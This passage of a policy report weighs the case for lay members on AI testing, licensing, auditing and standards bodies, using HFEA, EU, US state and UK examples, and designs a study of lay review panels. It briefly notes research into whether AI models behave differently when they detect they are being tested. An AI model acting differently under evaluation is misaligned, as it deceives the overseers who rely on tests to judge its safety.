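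The Edinburgh Futures Institute cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 60% of adults in Britain did not feel they had a meaningful say in government decisions about AI. Lord Chris Holmes' *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), a briefing for his proposed law, lists the lack of public participation among the things that have damaged trust, and criticises the AI Safety Institute's change of name to the AI Security Institute. Appointing two lay members would not do much for that 60%, few of whom would ever hear of them. The permanent citizens' assembly that the Edinburgh report recommends would be a better answer to this complaint. Lay members could still scrutinise the institute's smaller choices, which neither ministers nor an assembly would have time to examine.

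### What follows if a premise is only partly true

Each of the five premises is partly true. For each one, the table shows the conclusion that still holds after the premise is qualified.

| Premise, as qualified | Conclusion that survives |
|---|---|
| Lay seats played only a supporting part in embryo regulation | Lay seats may still be useful, but nobody should expect them to settle the AI debate without a statute, powers and clear limits |
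| AI bodies mix value judgements with forecasts | Lay members should share in choices about priorities, publication and risk to outsiders, but not in judging whether a test works |
| Lay people can follow plans and policies, but not most technical results | Lay members need plain summaries and an adviser who doesn't report to the testing team |
| AI experts have interests, though not always in favour of leniency | Untied experts should come first, with lay members alongside them |
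| Ministers and Parliament check the large choices but not the small ones | The large questions should go to Parliament, and lay members should look at what is left |

The rival proposals rest on fewer of these premises. The case for a commission of ethicists requires only that AI raises moral questions and that politicians haven't yet dealt with them, so it doesn't depend on whether lay people can read a test plan. The case for a citizens' assembly also requires that ordinary people can follow the issues, but an assembly can choose questions that suit them. The case for a lay seat on the institute requires every premise except the historical one, and the lay members would have to cope with whatever the testers were doing that month.

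That makes the lay seat the hardest of the three to justify, though it costs little and is easy to reverse. A small group of lay people with a say over the institute's priorities, publication policy and experiments on the public would withstand all five objections, but a lay majority like the HFEA's would not as long as the institute grants no licences and its most important work is technical.

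## Lay seats on AI licensing and standard-setting bodies

Someone who accepts the HFEA's lay majority can still oppose lay seats at a testing laboratory. On this view, lay members should sit on bodies that permit or forbid something or decide how much risk is acceptable, but not on bodies that only take measurements.

### Permitting and measuring

Drink-driving law illustrates the best case for this view. Police in England and Scotland measured alcohol in the same way, but in 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 to 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood while England stayed at 80. Chemists can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, and statisticians can estimate how much it raises the risk of a crash. Neither has special authority over how much extra risk other road users should put up with, so politicians chose the limit. They had no business adjusting the instruments, because the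 accuracy of a reading is a question of fact.

Licensing also suits lay members better than testing does, because licensing decisions come one at a time, while testing involves hundreds of small choices that staff would have to explain. Test results also persuade people partly because nobody votes on them, and a developer disputing a finding would have a much stronger case if a committee had approved it by five votes to three.

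The opposing argument is that choosing what to measure decides much of the outcome. Tired drivers also kill people, but police have no roadside test for tiredness and the law sets no numerical limit for it. A driver who has had four pints is therefore much easier to convict than one who hasn't slept, although no politician decided that tiredness mattered less.

AI laws depend on similar choices. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Illinois and New York instead place their heaviest duties on developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue (New York's threshold is in the text of its law on the State Senate website). These measures are good to use because they are easy to check, but a small company with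 a dangerous model could escape the heaviest state duties. Testing laboratories make the same sort of choice when they decide which abilities to look for.

The opposing case gives a good reason for lay members to help choose what to measure, but no reason for them to help run the tests. Their role should therefore depend on the type of decision rather than the type of body. A licensing body also takes measurements, and an institute that licenses nobody still has to choose its priorities.

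A regulator's power to block products may not be enough to justify lay seats. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block the release of models that fail high standards. That agency certifies aircraft under a single administrator, without a lay board. Its best-known failure involved the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Critics blamed the agency for leaving too much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and the natural remedy for that is more engineers from outside the company rather than lay members.

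Aviation regulators can probably manage without lay members because nearly everyone agrees that airliners shouldn't crash. People agree much less about how much risk to accept from AI, as the Lords' debates of January 2026 showed. The case for a lay vote is therefore strongest where a body has the power to decide and the public disagrees about values.

### What the AI bodies decide

The table lists the main bodies with power over advanced AI, or proposed to have it, in late 2026.

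| Law or bill | What the body decides | Place for the public |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: AI Office | Whether the developer of a general-purpose model has broken the rules, and what should follow | None; Commission officials run it |
| EU AI Act: Advisory Forum | Nothing; it advises | Civil society groups with expertise in AI |
| EU AI Act: Scientific Panel | Nothing; it advises | None; the members are independent experts |
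| California's SB 813 | Which auditors the state designates as expert in AI risk | Consumer, labour and civil society groups, which the state consults "as appropriate" |
| California's AB 1405 | Which auditors may sell AI audits from 2029 | Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct |
| Illinois's SB 315 | How developers report safety incidents | Anyone may report an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Detailed rules for developers of advanced models | No reserved seat |
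| Lord Holmes's bill in the UK | Which auditors to accredit, and where existing regulators leave gaps | A duty to engage and consult the public |

None of these gives a lay member a vote. In California and Illinois, the public's main role is to report problems after they occur.

**The European Union.** The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's subjects include systemic risk, the classification of models and methods of evaluation (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). Classification determines which models face extra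 duties and is one of the choices that most needs an outsider, but the panel advising on it is made up of experts.

The forum's membership is broader. The Act requires a balance of "commercial and non-commercial interests" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 67 Advisory Forum*), but it also tells the Commission to choose people with recognised expertise in AI. This is the opposite of an exclusion test, since a developer's head of policy could join but a retired bus driver who had never worked on AI could not.

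The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counted 36 from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth, and complained that this was too few. ECNL works on the law affecting civil society and has a member on the forum. Its count is a rough guide to how many members have no commercial interest, because trade associations can register as non-profits, while some academics with no commercial interest may fall outside the 36.

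ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission finished choosing members nine months after applications closed, so the forum didn't exist when officials were preparing guidelines on high-risk AI in early 2026. In July it still had no rules of procedure and no co-chairs. The law requires only two meetings a year, according to the European Commission's *Article 67*. A body that size can't examine an individual model in those meetings, so its influence will depend on who does the work between them.

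California came close to reserving a public seat. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood on 1 July, when it would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or deploy AI. The other five would have been an academic who researched AI safety, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general, though the last two could have sent someone else.

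The civil society and worker places were interest-group seats, not lay seats. The bill had no exclusion test, so a former employee of an AI developer who had moved to a policy institute could have filled the civil society seat. Still, the commission's higher tier of standards had to address whether a system's level of risk was appropriate, given who might be harmed and how badly, and outsiders could usefully have voted on that question.

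The California Chamber of Commerce objected that "no seven individuals" could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and every other use of AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists. This is a good reason not to have seven people write technical methods by themselves, and the committee's analysts suggested more staff or working groups in response. But it is a poor argument against the civil society seat, because none of the seven could master every field and adding engineers wouldn't settle how much risk is appropriate.

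The legislature dropped the commission, including its seats for civil society and workers, before the governor signed the bill on 9 September. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must instead convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society groups have no guaranteed place in them.

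The final law also shifts the first choice of what to measure to private auditors. An auditor seeking the state's designation must propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the agency then considers. These firms hope to sell audits to developers, who may pay market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A lay member of the agency's working groups could at least ask which harms an applicant had left out. No developer has to hire a designated auditor, though, so a bad choice of measurements would do less damage than it would in a licensing system.

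A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. From January 2029, auditors must register to sell certain AI audits in California, and the state can remove those who break the rules, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This is close to a licensing system for auditors, though not for AI itself.

If an accountant breaks the AI audit rules, the California Board of Accountancy must investigate, and by law eight of its 15 members must come from outside accountancy. An accountant who audits AI badly may therefore answer to a body with a lay majority, while a software engineer who does the same answers to officials. Nobody seems to have planned this as a way of bringing the public into AI regulation, but it would be easy to extend to all AI auditors.

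Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, and its annual independent audits begin in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires a large developer to write and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor's report covers, among other things, whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and what conflicts of interest the audit staff have. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

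Someone with no knowledge of auditing would add little to the audit team, because auditors mainly check whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. The developer already made the more important choice, how much risk to accept, when it wrote the framework. The agency that administers the law, which otherwise deals with emergencies and homeland security, doesn't make that choice.

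New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. The office reports to the department's superintendent, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so a lay member would have no board to join. A lay advisory committee could comment on draft rules, but the superintendent could ignore its comments.

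In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft that would give licensing powers to the American centre set up to test AI. The centre would license the organisations that audit advanced AI developers, write their conflict-of-interest rules and suspend those that broke them. It would also continue to evaluate AI systems. Even if lay members belong only on licensing bodies, the centre should then have them for its licensing work.

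The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 gives no public body licensing power. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. Their commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. That committee would be closer to decisions about acceptable risk than any state agency. A company could put an outsider on the committee, but it would choose that person itself, and the accord is voluntary.

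**The United Kingdom.** In February 2026 Britain had at least 13 regulators whose work involved AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

In January 2026, James Drayson, who runs a small British AI company, told the committee that the present system was "the Wild West" because each developer decides which tests are correct before it releases a model, according to the transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI*. A regulator could instead decide which tests to run and what result is good enough, and lay members could reasonably vote on both.

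Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill for such a body in November 2023. *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025) includes the text. The bill's AI Authority would look for gaps between existing regulators, assess risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. Every business using AI would have to let these auditors audit it. The Authority would also have to run a "meaningful, long-term" programme of public engagement.

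The bill has no rules on who sits on the Authority. A minister would create the body by regulations and could later change its functions or dissolve it, after consulting whomever he thought appropriate. People who took part in the engagement programme wouldn't vote on which auditors to accredit. A schedule on membership, like the HFEA's, would fix this and give the Authority some protection from ministers.

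The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, wants a stronger watchdog that could block AI deployments. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that the watchdog would be independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. A board made up entirely of university computer scientists could meet those conditions. But a body that could block an AI system in a hospital would make the kind of decision for which Parliament gave the HFEA a lay majority.

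### How technical standards are written

Laws on AI often leave the details to technical standards, which are published specifications for how to do something, such as test a product or manage its risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). An international standard takes shape in four main stages:

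1. A member proposes a subject, and the members vote on whether to take it up.
2. Each national body nominates experts, who draft the text in a working group and try to reach a consensus.
3. National committees of volunteers comment on the drafts, and the working group answers the comments.
4. The national bodies vote. A standard needs the support of two thirds of the members taking part, and no more than a quarter of all the votes may be against it.

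Europe has its own standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC for most products and ETSI for telecommunications. Like ISO, CEN and CENELEC work through national members, but countries' votes carry different weights and members must adopt the resulting standards. Many of ETSI's members are companies, which take part directly.

Standards are usually voluntary, but European law gives some of them more force. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk uses of AI. If the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's official journal, anyone who follows that standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

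The AI Act says that the remaining risk of a high-risk system must be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no general figure. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards committees. A committee could also leave the question to companies. ISO's 2023 standard on managing AI, for example, requires an organisation to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A company can therefore follow the standard without any outsider having judged whether its limit is reasonable.

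### Who can afford to attend

Employers, rather than standards bodies, generally pay the experts who write standards, letting them spend working time on drafts and meetings, often for several years. A large technology company can afford to send people to several working groups at once, and has reason to, because a standard that suits its products will save it money. A consumer group may have one person following dozens of committees, and a small company may have nobody to spare. The Chamber of Commerce praised the standards organisations for taking many years to reach consensus among specialists, but the time this takes also excludes most other people.

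Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the 143 members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. National bodies cast the votes, so this doesn't prove that companies got the standards they wanted, but it does suggest that the drafters knew companies' problems best.

To correct the imbalance, a 2012 EU regulation requires the standards organisations to help consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses take part, and the EU funds an organisation for each group. The consumers' organisation, ANEC, can send experts to committees and comment on drafts, but it has no vote at CEN or CENELEC. In 2022 the EU gave national standards bodies the sole right to make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. This reduced companies' power at ETSI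 but did not give consumers a vote.

A consumer can have more formal power in a national committee. BSI pays the expenses of a network of volunteers who represent consumers and the public on its committees. They help settle the British position, and an outsider can most easily affect a British vote at that stage. Other countries may send no consumer representatives, so even a well-briefed British volunteer has to hope that foreign delegations raise the same points.

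The EU's Advisory Forum, which advises on standards among other matters, may not change this. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which draft the standards, are three of its five permanent members, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency, which is another. It helps that the drafters can hear criticism directly, but they will remain on the forum after the civil society members' two-year terms end.

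### Evidence that consumer representatives matter

Lay participation has most clearly succeeded in getting new standards written. ISO's consumer policy committee suggested work on social responsibility in 2001, which led to a standard published in 2010. The working group that wrote it gave consumers, trade unions and campaign groups their own places alongside industry and government. The committee also started the work behind ISO's 2023 standard on building privacy into consumer products.

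These two cases support the claim that outsiders help most before measurement begins. Neither shows that consumer representatives can change a number in a draft that engineers are already debating. The social responsibility standard is also guidance that companies can't certify against, so industry had less to lose by agreeing to it than it would by agreeing to a limit on AI risk.

ISO committees record the comments they receive on a draft and what they decided to do about each one, so it should be possible to collect better evidence. A researcher with access could compare how often committees accept comments from consumer representatives and from companies, separating corrections of wording from changes of substance. The comparison would miss points settled informally, and a consumer group might have a higher acceptance rate simply because it asked for less. The results would still be more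 informative than attendance lists or consumer organisations' own accounts of their victories.

Another obstacle is that people usually have to buy a standard before they can read it. In 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the release of four toy safety standards because they formed part of EU law. A parent will find it hard to object to an AI standard for schools without seeing the draft.

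### Matching the seat to the function

Advisory members read the papers and join the discussion, but only voting members share in the decision. A body with several functions may need lay members for some of them but not others.

| Function | Lay seat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Advisory, on the test plan only | People can disagree about which dangers to look for and what risks a test may pose to outsiders, but a vote can't make a result more accurate |
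| Set thresholds | Voting | Expertise can show how likely a harm is, but not how much of it the public should accept |
| License | Voting | Each decision applies a view of acceptable risk to a company that regulators may know well, so both values and capture matter |
| Audit | None on the audit team; voting on the body that disciplines auditors | Auditors check conduct against written requirements, but those whom developers pay have a reason to be lenient |
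| Write standards | Advisory, from the choice of subject onwards | Drafting takes years of specialist work; a public body with lay voters should set any limit on acceptable risk |
| Advise | Advisory, with the right to publish a dissent | Someone else decides, and that person should know if the lay members disagreed |

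## How a lay seat on an AI body could be designed and tested

A law that reserved seats for lay people on an AI body would first have to define "lay". Recent AI laws have no test for who is excluded, so the embryo law's test is a better starting point. But AI has no register of practitioners like the one for doctors, and far more people have some financial tie to the industry.

### A definition of "lay" for AI

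A lay member of an AI body could be someone who:

1. has never worked on building, testing, selling or lobbying for general-purpose AI models, whether for a company, a university or a government;
2. has not, in the past five years, taken fees or research money from a company that develops such models, or run an organisation that did;
3. owns no shares in such a company, except through a fund whose investments somebody else chooses.

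The first rule lasts for life, like the test in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, because people keep friends and ways of thinking from a career long after it ends. It covers only people who worked on the models, so that a former Amazon warehouse packer, for example, isn't disqualified because Amazon builds its own.

The table compares this draft with a looser rule, which bars only a developer's current employees, and a stricter one, which bars anyone who has ever worked in software or has any financial tie to a developer.

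| Person | Draft test | Looser line | Stricter line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former laboratory employee | Not lay, if the job involved the models | Lay | Not lay |
| Holder of technology shares through a pension fund | Lay | Lay | Not lay |
| Academic funded by a developer | Not lay until five years after the money stops | Lay | Not lay |
| Software engineer in a bank | Lay | Lay | Not lay |
| Campaigner | Lay, unless she runs a group that takes developers' money | Lay | Lay, if the group has no such donors |
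| Artist whose work a developer used in training | Lay, unless the developer paid her | Lay | Not lay, if the developer paid her |

The looser line has a precedent in the US Department of Energy's *Unaffiliated IRB Member*, which sets out who counts as an outsider on the boards that review the department's secret research on people. The member must hold a security clearance and must not currently work for the federal government or one of the department's site contractors. A similar rule for an AI body would let someone take a lay seat as soon as they left a developer.

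The draft test excludes people who left an AI developer because its work alarmed them, and who know where to look for problems. That is a loss, but they could take professional seats. The AI Security Institute already has plenty of experience from inside developers. It says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

Without the exception for funds, the third rule would bar most employees in Britain, whose workplace pensions commonly hold shares in Microsoft and in Google's parent company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a similar distinction in its agreement with Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair. He sold his stakes in Anthropic and three other AI companies at their June 2023 value, so that he would gain nothing from later rises, but the agreement is more lenient about passive minority holdings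 in collective funds. The exception would also cover a fund that invests only in AI companies, so members should have to disclose such holdings.

The bank's software engineer is a harder case. She could read a test plan and notice that nobody was monitoring the test, but she may share the testers' outlook and hope to work with them one day. A body with eight lay seats can include one or two people like her, but a body with two probably shouldn't.

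Campaigners should pass the test, because excluding people for their opinions would let ministers keep out their critics. When the Ministry of Defence (2023) advertised for lay members of its research ethics committee, for example, it required candidates to declare political activity but did not bar them for it. However, someone who has promised to oppose every licence can't give an applicant a fair hearing, so they should advise on priorities and stay out of licensing votes.

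Oddly, the draft disqualifies an artist for five years if she sold a developer the right to use her work, but not if the developer took it without asking, though she may be much angrier in the second case. If she is suing the company, the ordinary conflict-of-interest rules should keep her out of decisions about it. Barring everyone whose work ended up in training data would exclude almost anyone who has written a blog.

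### A 12-member authority

The case for a lay majority applies only to bodies that license AI or set limits on it. Suppose Parliament gave those powers to a 12-member authority and copied the HFEA's formula. The chair and deputy would be lay, and at least a third but fewer than half of the other ten members would be professionals. The authority would therefore have exactly four professional members and eight lay members.

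Four professionals is a small number for the subject. The British institute works on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, The Star reports. It also studies whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. With one professional for each of these fields, none could check another's judgement. If each missed one meeting in four, through illness or a conflict of interest, about a quarter of the meetings would have two or fewer of them present.

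Under the draft test, a virologist who has never worked on AI counts as lay and could take one of the eight lay seats, which eases the shortage. But if ministers filled several lay seats this way, the authority would in practice be a panel of scientists, despite its legal lay majority.

The table compares the HFEA's formula with two obvious alternatives, assuming that everyone votes and the chair has a casting vote.

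| Design | Lay votes | Professional votes | Lay votes the professionals need to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFEA formula | 8 | 4 | Three, or two if one is the chair's |
| Equal numbers | 6 | 6 | One |
| HFEA formula plus non-voting expert advisers | 8 | 4 | Three, or two if one is the chair's |

Equal numbers of lay and professional members would bring in two more specialists, and the six lay members could still win a tie through the chair's casting vote. But all six would have to agree every time, and one lay absence would give the professionals a majority.

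Advisers are the better choice for a licensing body, because the authority could have as many as it needs, including people who currently work for developers, without changing the balance of votes. A duty to give written reasons for rejecting their advice, like the HFEA Licence Committee's, would protect the experts from being ignored by a lay majority. But the best researchers may not want to prepare for meetings at which they can't vote.

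### Outsiders with security clearance

Lay members would need security clearance to help decide whether to publish a dangerous finding. According to *National security vetting* (2024), Britain's Security Check clearance gives regular access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. It involves checks of criminal records, credit history and the Security Service's files. Developed Vetting, for people who regularly handle TOP SECRET material, adds a long interview, a full financial review and interviews with referees.

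The Ministry of Defence's ethics committee shows that lay people can pass such checks. Its 18 members are independent of the ministry, and the 2023 advertisement required lay members to be UK nationals with Security Check clearance and experience on an ethics committee. Clearance also takes time. UKSV, the government's vetting service, won't tell applicants exactly how long it will take, and the Ministry of Defence (2023) told expert candidates in the same recruitment round to expect to start six months after applications closed.

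Norway's EOS Committee oversees the intelligence and security services. Parliament elects its seven members, and people who have worked in those services are not eligible. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), all seven hold top-level clearance. They can search the services' computer systems without telling the services what they are looking for. In 2025 the committee carried out 18 inspections, and in November it reported publicly that the foreign intelligence service had unlawfully stored the content of communications.

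An AI body could copy how Norway gives security clearance to members of the committee that oversees its intelligence services. Parliament's own administration handles the clearance and parliament's leadership hears appeals, so the services can't remove a critic by refusing clearance. In Britain, the department responsible for a post sets the level of vetting, so the AI Security Institute's own department would decide how closely to vet its lay members.

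Norway's members aren't ordinary citizens, though. Five of the seven come from politics, and both the chair and her deputy are former defence ministers, who were once responsible for the military intelligence service. The previous chair left in February 2025 to become justice minister, which put her in charge of the police security service she had been overseeing. The committee checks whether the services obey the law and may not review their priorities or effectiveness. Lay members of an AI institute would mostly be there to question priorities, so Norway's example shows that outsiders can handle secrets, but it is little evidence of whether they would be useful in that role.

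The United States has a precedent closer to research. After an inquiry into Cold War radiation experiments on people, President Clinton's memorandum *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (Federal Register, 1997) told agencies to propose new rules for secret studies. The inquiry had wanted a panel of non-government experts and citizens with security clearance. Clinton instead called for only one outsider with clearance on each review board, but he let any board member who disagreed with an approval appeal to the head of the agency, and then to the White House science office, which could stop the study.

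Rules the Energy Department issued in January 2016 provide for an outside member with a security clearance on its review boards (Aftergood, 2016, *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy*). According to the department, the boards can't vote on secret research unless that member and a non-scientist are present.

British policing has a more modest version, in which vetted volunteers from the public make unannounced visits to police cells to check how officers treat the people inside.

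### Terms of appointment

The table suggests terms for the 12-member authority. Most would also suit a small advisory panel at a testing institute.

| Term | Suggested rule | Reason or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The Official Secrets Act applies, but lay members may discuss papers among themselves and with a cleared adviser | HFEA members may discuss committee papers only at the formal meeting, which leaves a puzzled member with nobody to ask |
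| Training | Two days at the start and one day a year, with no previous committee experience required | The Ministry of Defence asks for five hours a year, but from people who already know the work |
| Pay | £380 a day for two days a month | This is the Ministry of Defence's rate and comes to £9,120 a year |
| Length of term | One term of four years | Norway allows two terms, but a member who can't return has no reason to please the minister |
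| Quorum | Seven, with a lay majority and at least two professionals | Under the HFEA's one-third rule, four professionals could meet alone unless the chair stopped them |
| Written reasons | The body records its findings, what it considered and why it rejected any member's advice | The HFEA's Licence Committee does most of this already |
| Dissent | The body publishes it with the decision, or sends it to cleared MPs if the reasons are secret | The American memorandum gave dissenters an appeal |

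Eight lay members on these terms would cost about £73,000 a year in fees, roughly 0.1% of the AI Security Institute's annual funding. Staff time would cost more, because staff would have to write summaries that a newcomer can follow.

A published dissent is of little use if the lay member can't say what she objected to. In Britain, a dissent that must stay secret could go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee the spy agencies. They could question the minister in private and at least tell the public that a dissent existed.

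Speed is a harder problem. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. A panel that met monthly would usually miss a decision made that quickly, so two lay members should be on call for urgent cases and report to the others afterwards.

### A test of whether the seats work

An institute could start by comparing its work before and after the lay members join. For at least six months beforehand, staff would record, for every test plan:

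- which risks the plan covered, and which ones staff considered and dropped;
- whether it named the outsiders whom the test could harm, and who would be monitoring it;
- what changed between the first draft and the final version, and who asked for the change;
- how long approval took, and how long the institute then took to publish the results.

Afterwards they would record the same things, plus who raised each point and whether the staff accepted it. HFEA minutes normally leave out who raised a point. Norwegian law offers a model for annual reporting, since it requires the EOS Committee to list the measures it asked for and what happened as a result.

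A comparison over time can't settle the question alone, because the AI Security Institute changed the security of its tests after the July 2026 incident and its plans should improve in 2027 whoever reads them. A fairer method would assign each plan at random to a panel of staff only, staff and two independent experts, or staff and two lay members. The panel with experts is essential because, without it, an improvement might only show that two more people had read the plan.

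The panels should also receive some invented plans with deliberate mistakes, such as a test with live internet access and no monitoring, or a persuasion study that never corrects the false beliefs it creates, so that researchers know which mistakes there are to find. If panels of staff caught one kind of mistake 30% of the time and panels with lay members caught it 50% of the time, researchers would need roughly 90 plans for each type of panel to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need several panels of each type, because one unusually perceptive lay member could otherwise decide the result.

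Staff may write more careful plans if they know an outsider might read them. This would be a benefit of lay seats, but it would also shrink the gap between the panels, which is another reason to keep the earlier records.

The researchers should publish in advance which results would count against lay seats:

- **Experts do as well:** if panels with independent experts find as many risks to outsiders and problems with consent as panels with lay members, the institute should appoint experts.
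- **The changes are only to wording:** if nearly all the points that staff accept from lay members concern clarity, a paid reader could do the job without a seat.
- **Lay members fall silent:** if they raise fewer points each year while the planted mistakes still get through, the institute has absorbed them.
- **Reviews come too late:** if waiting for lay members regularly delays warnings about a released model, the seats may do more harm than good.

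A fifth possible result, which would be harder to interpret, is that staff reject good points raised by lay members, but assessors who don't know who made them side with the lay members. That would count against advisory seats but in favour of giving lay members a vote, at least on experiments that could harm outsiders.

Researchers from outside the institute should run the study, because the institute's managers would be assessing their own work. The researchers would need clearance too, or would have to rely on the invented plans. If lay members serve single four-year terms, the results could be ready before ministers have to decide whether to replace the first group.
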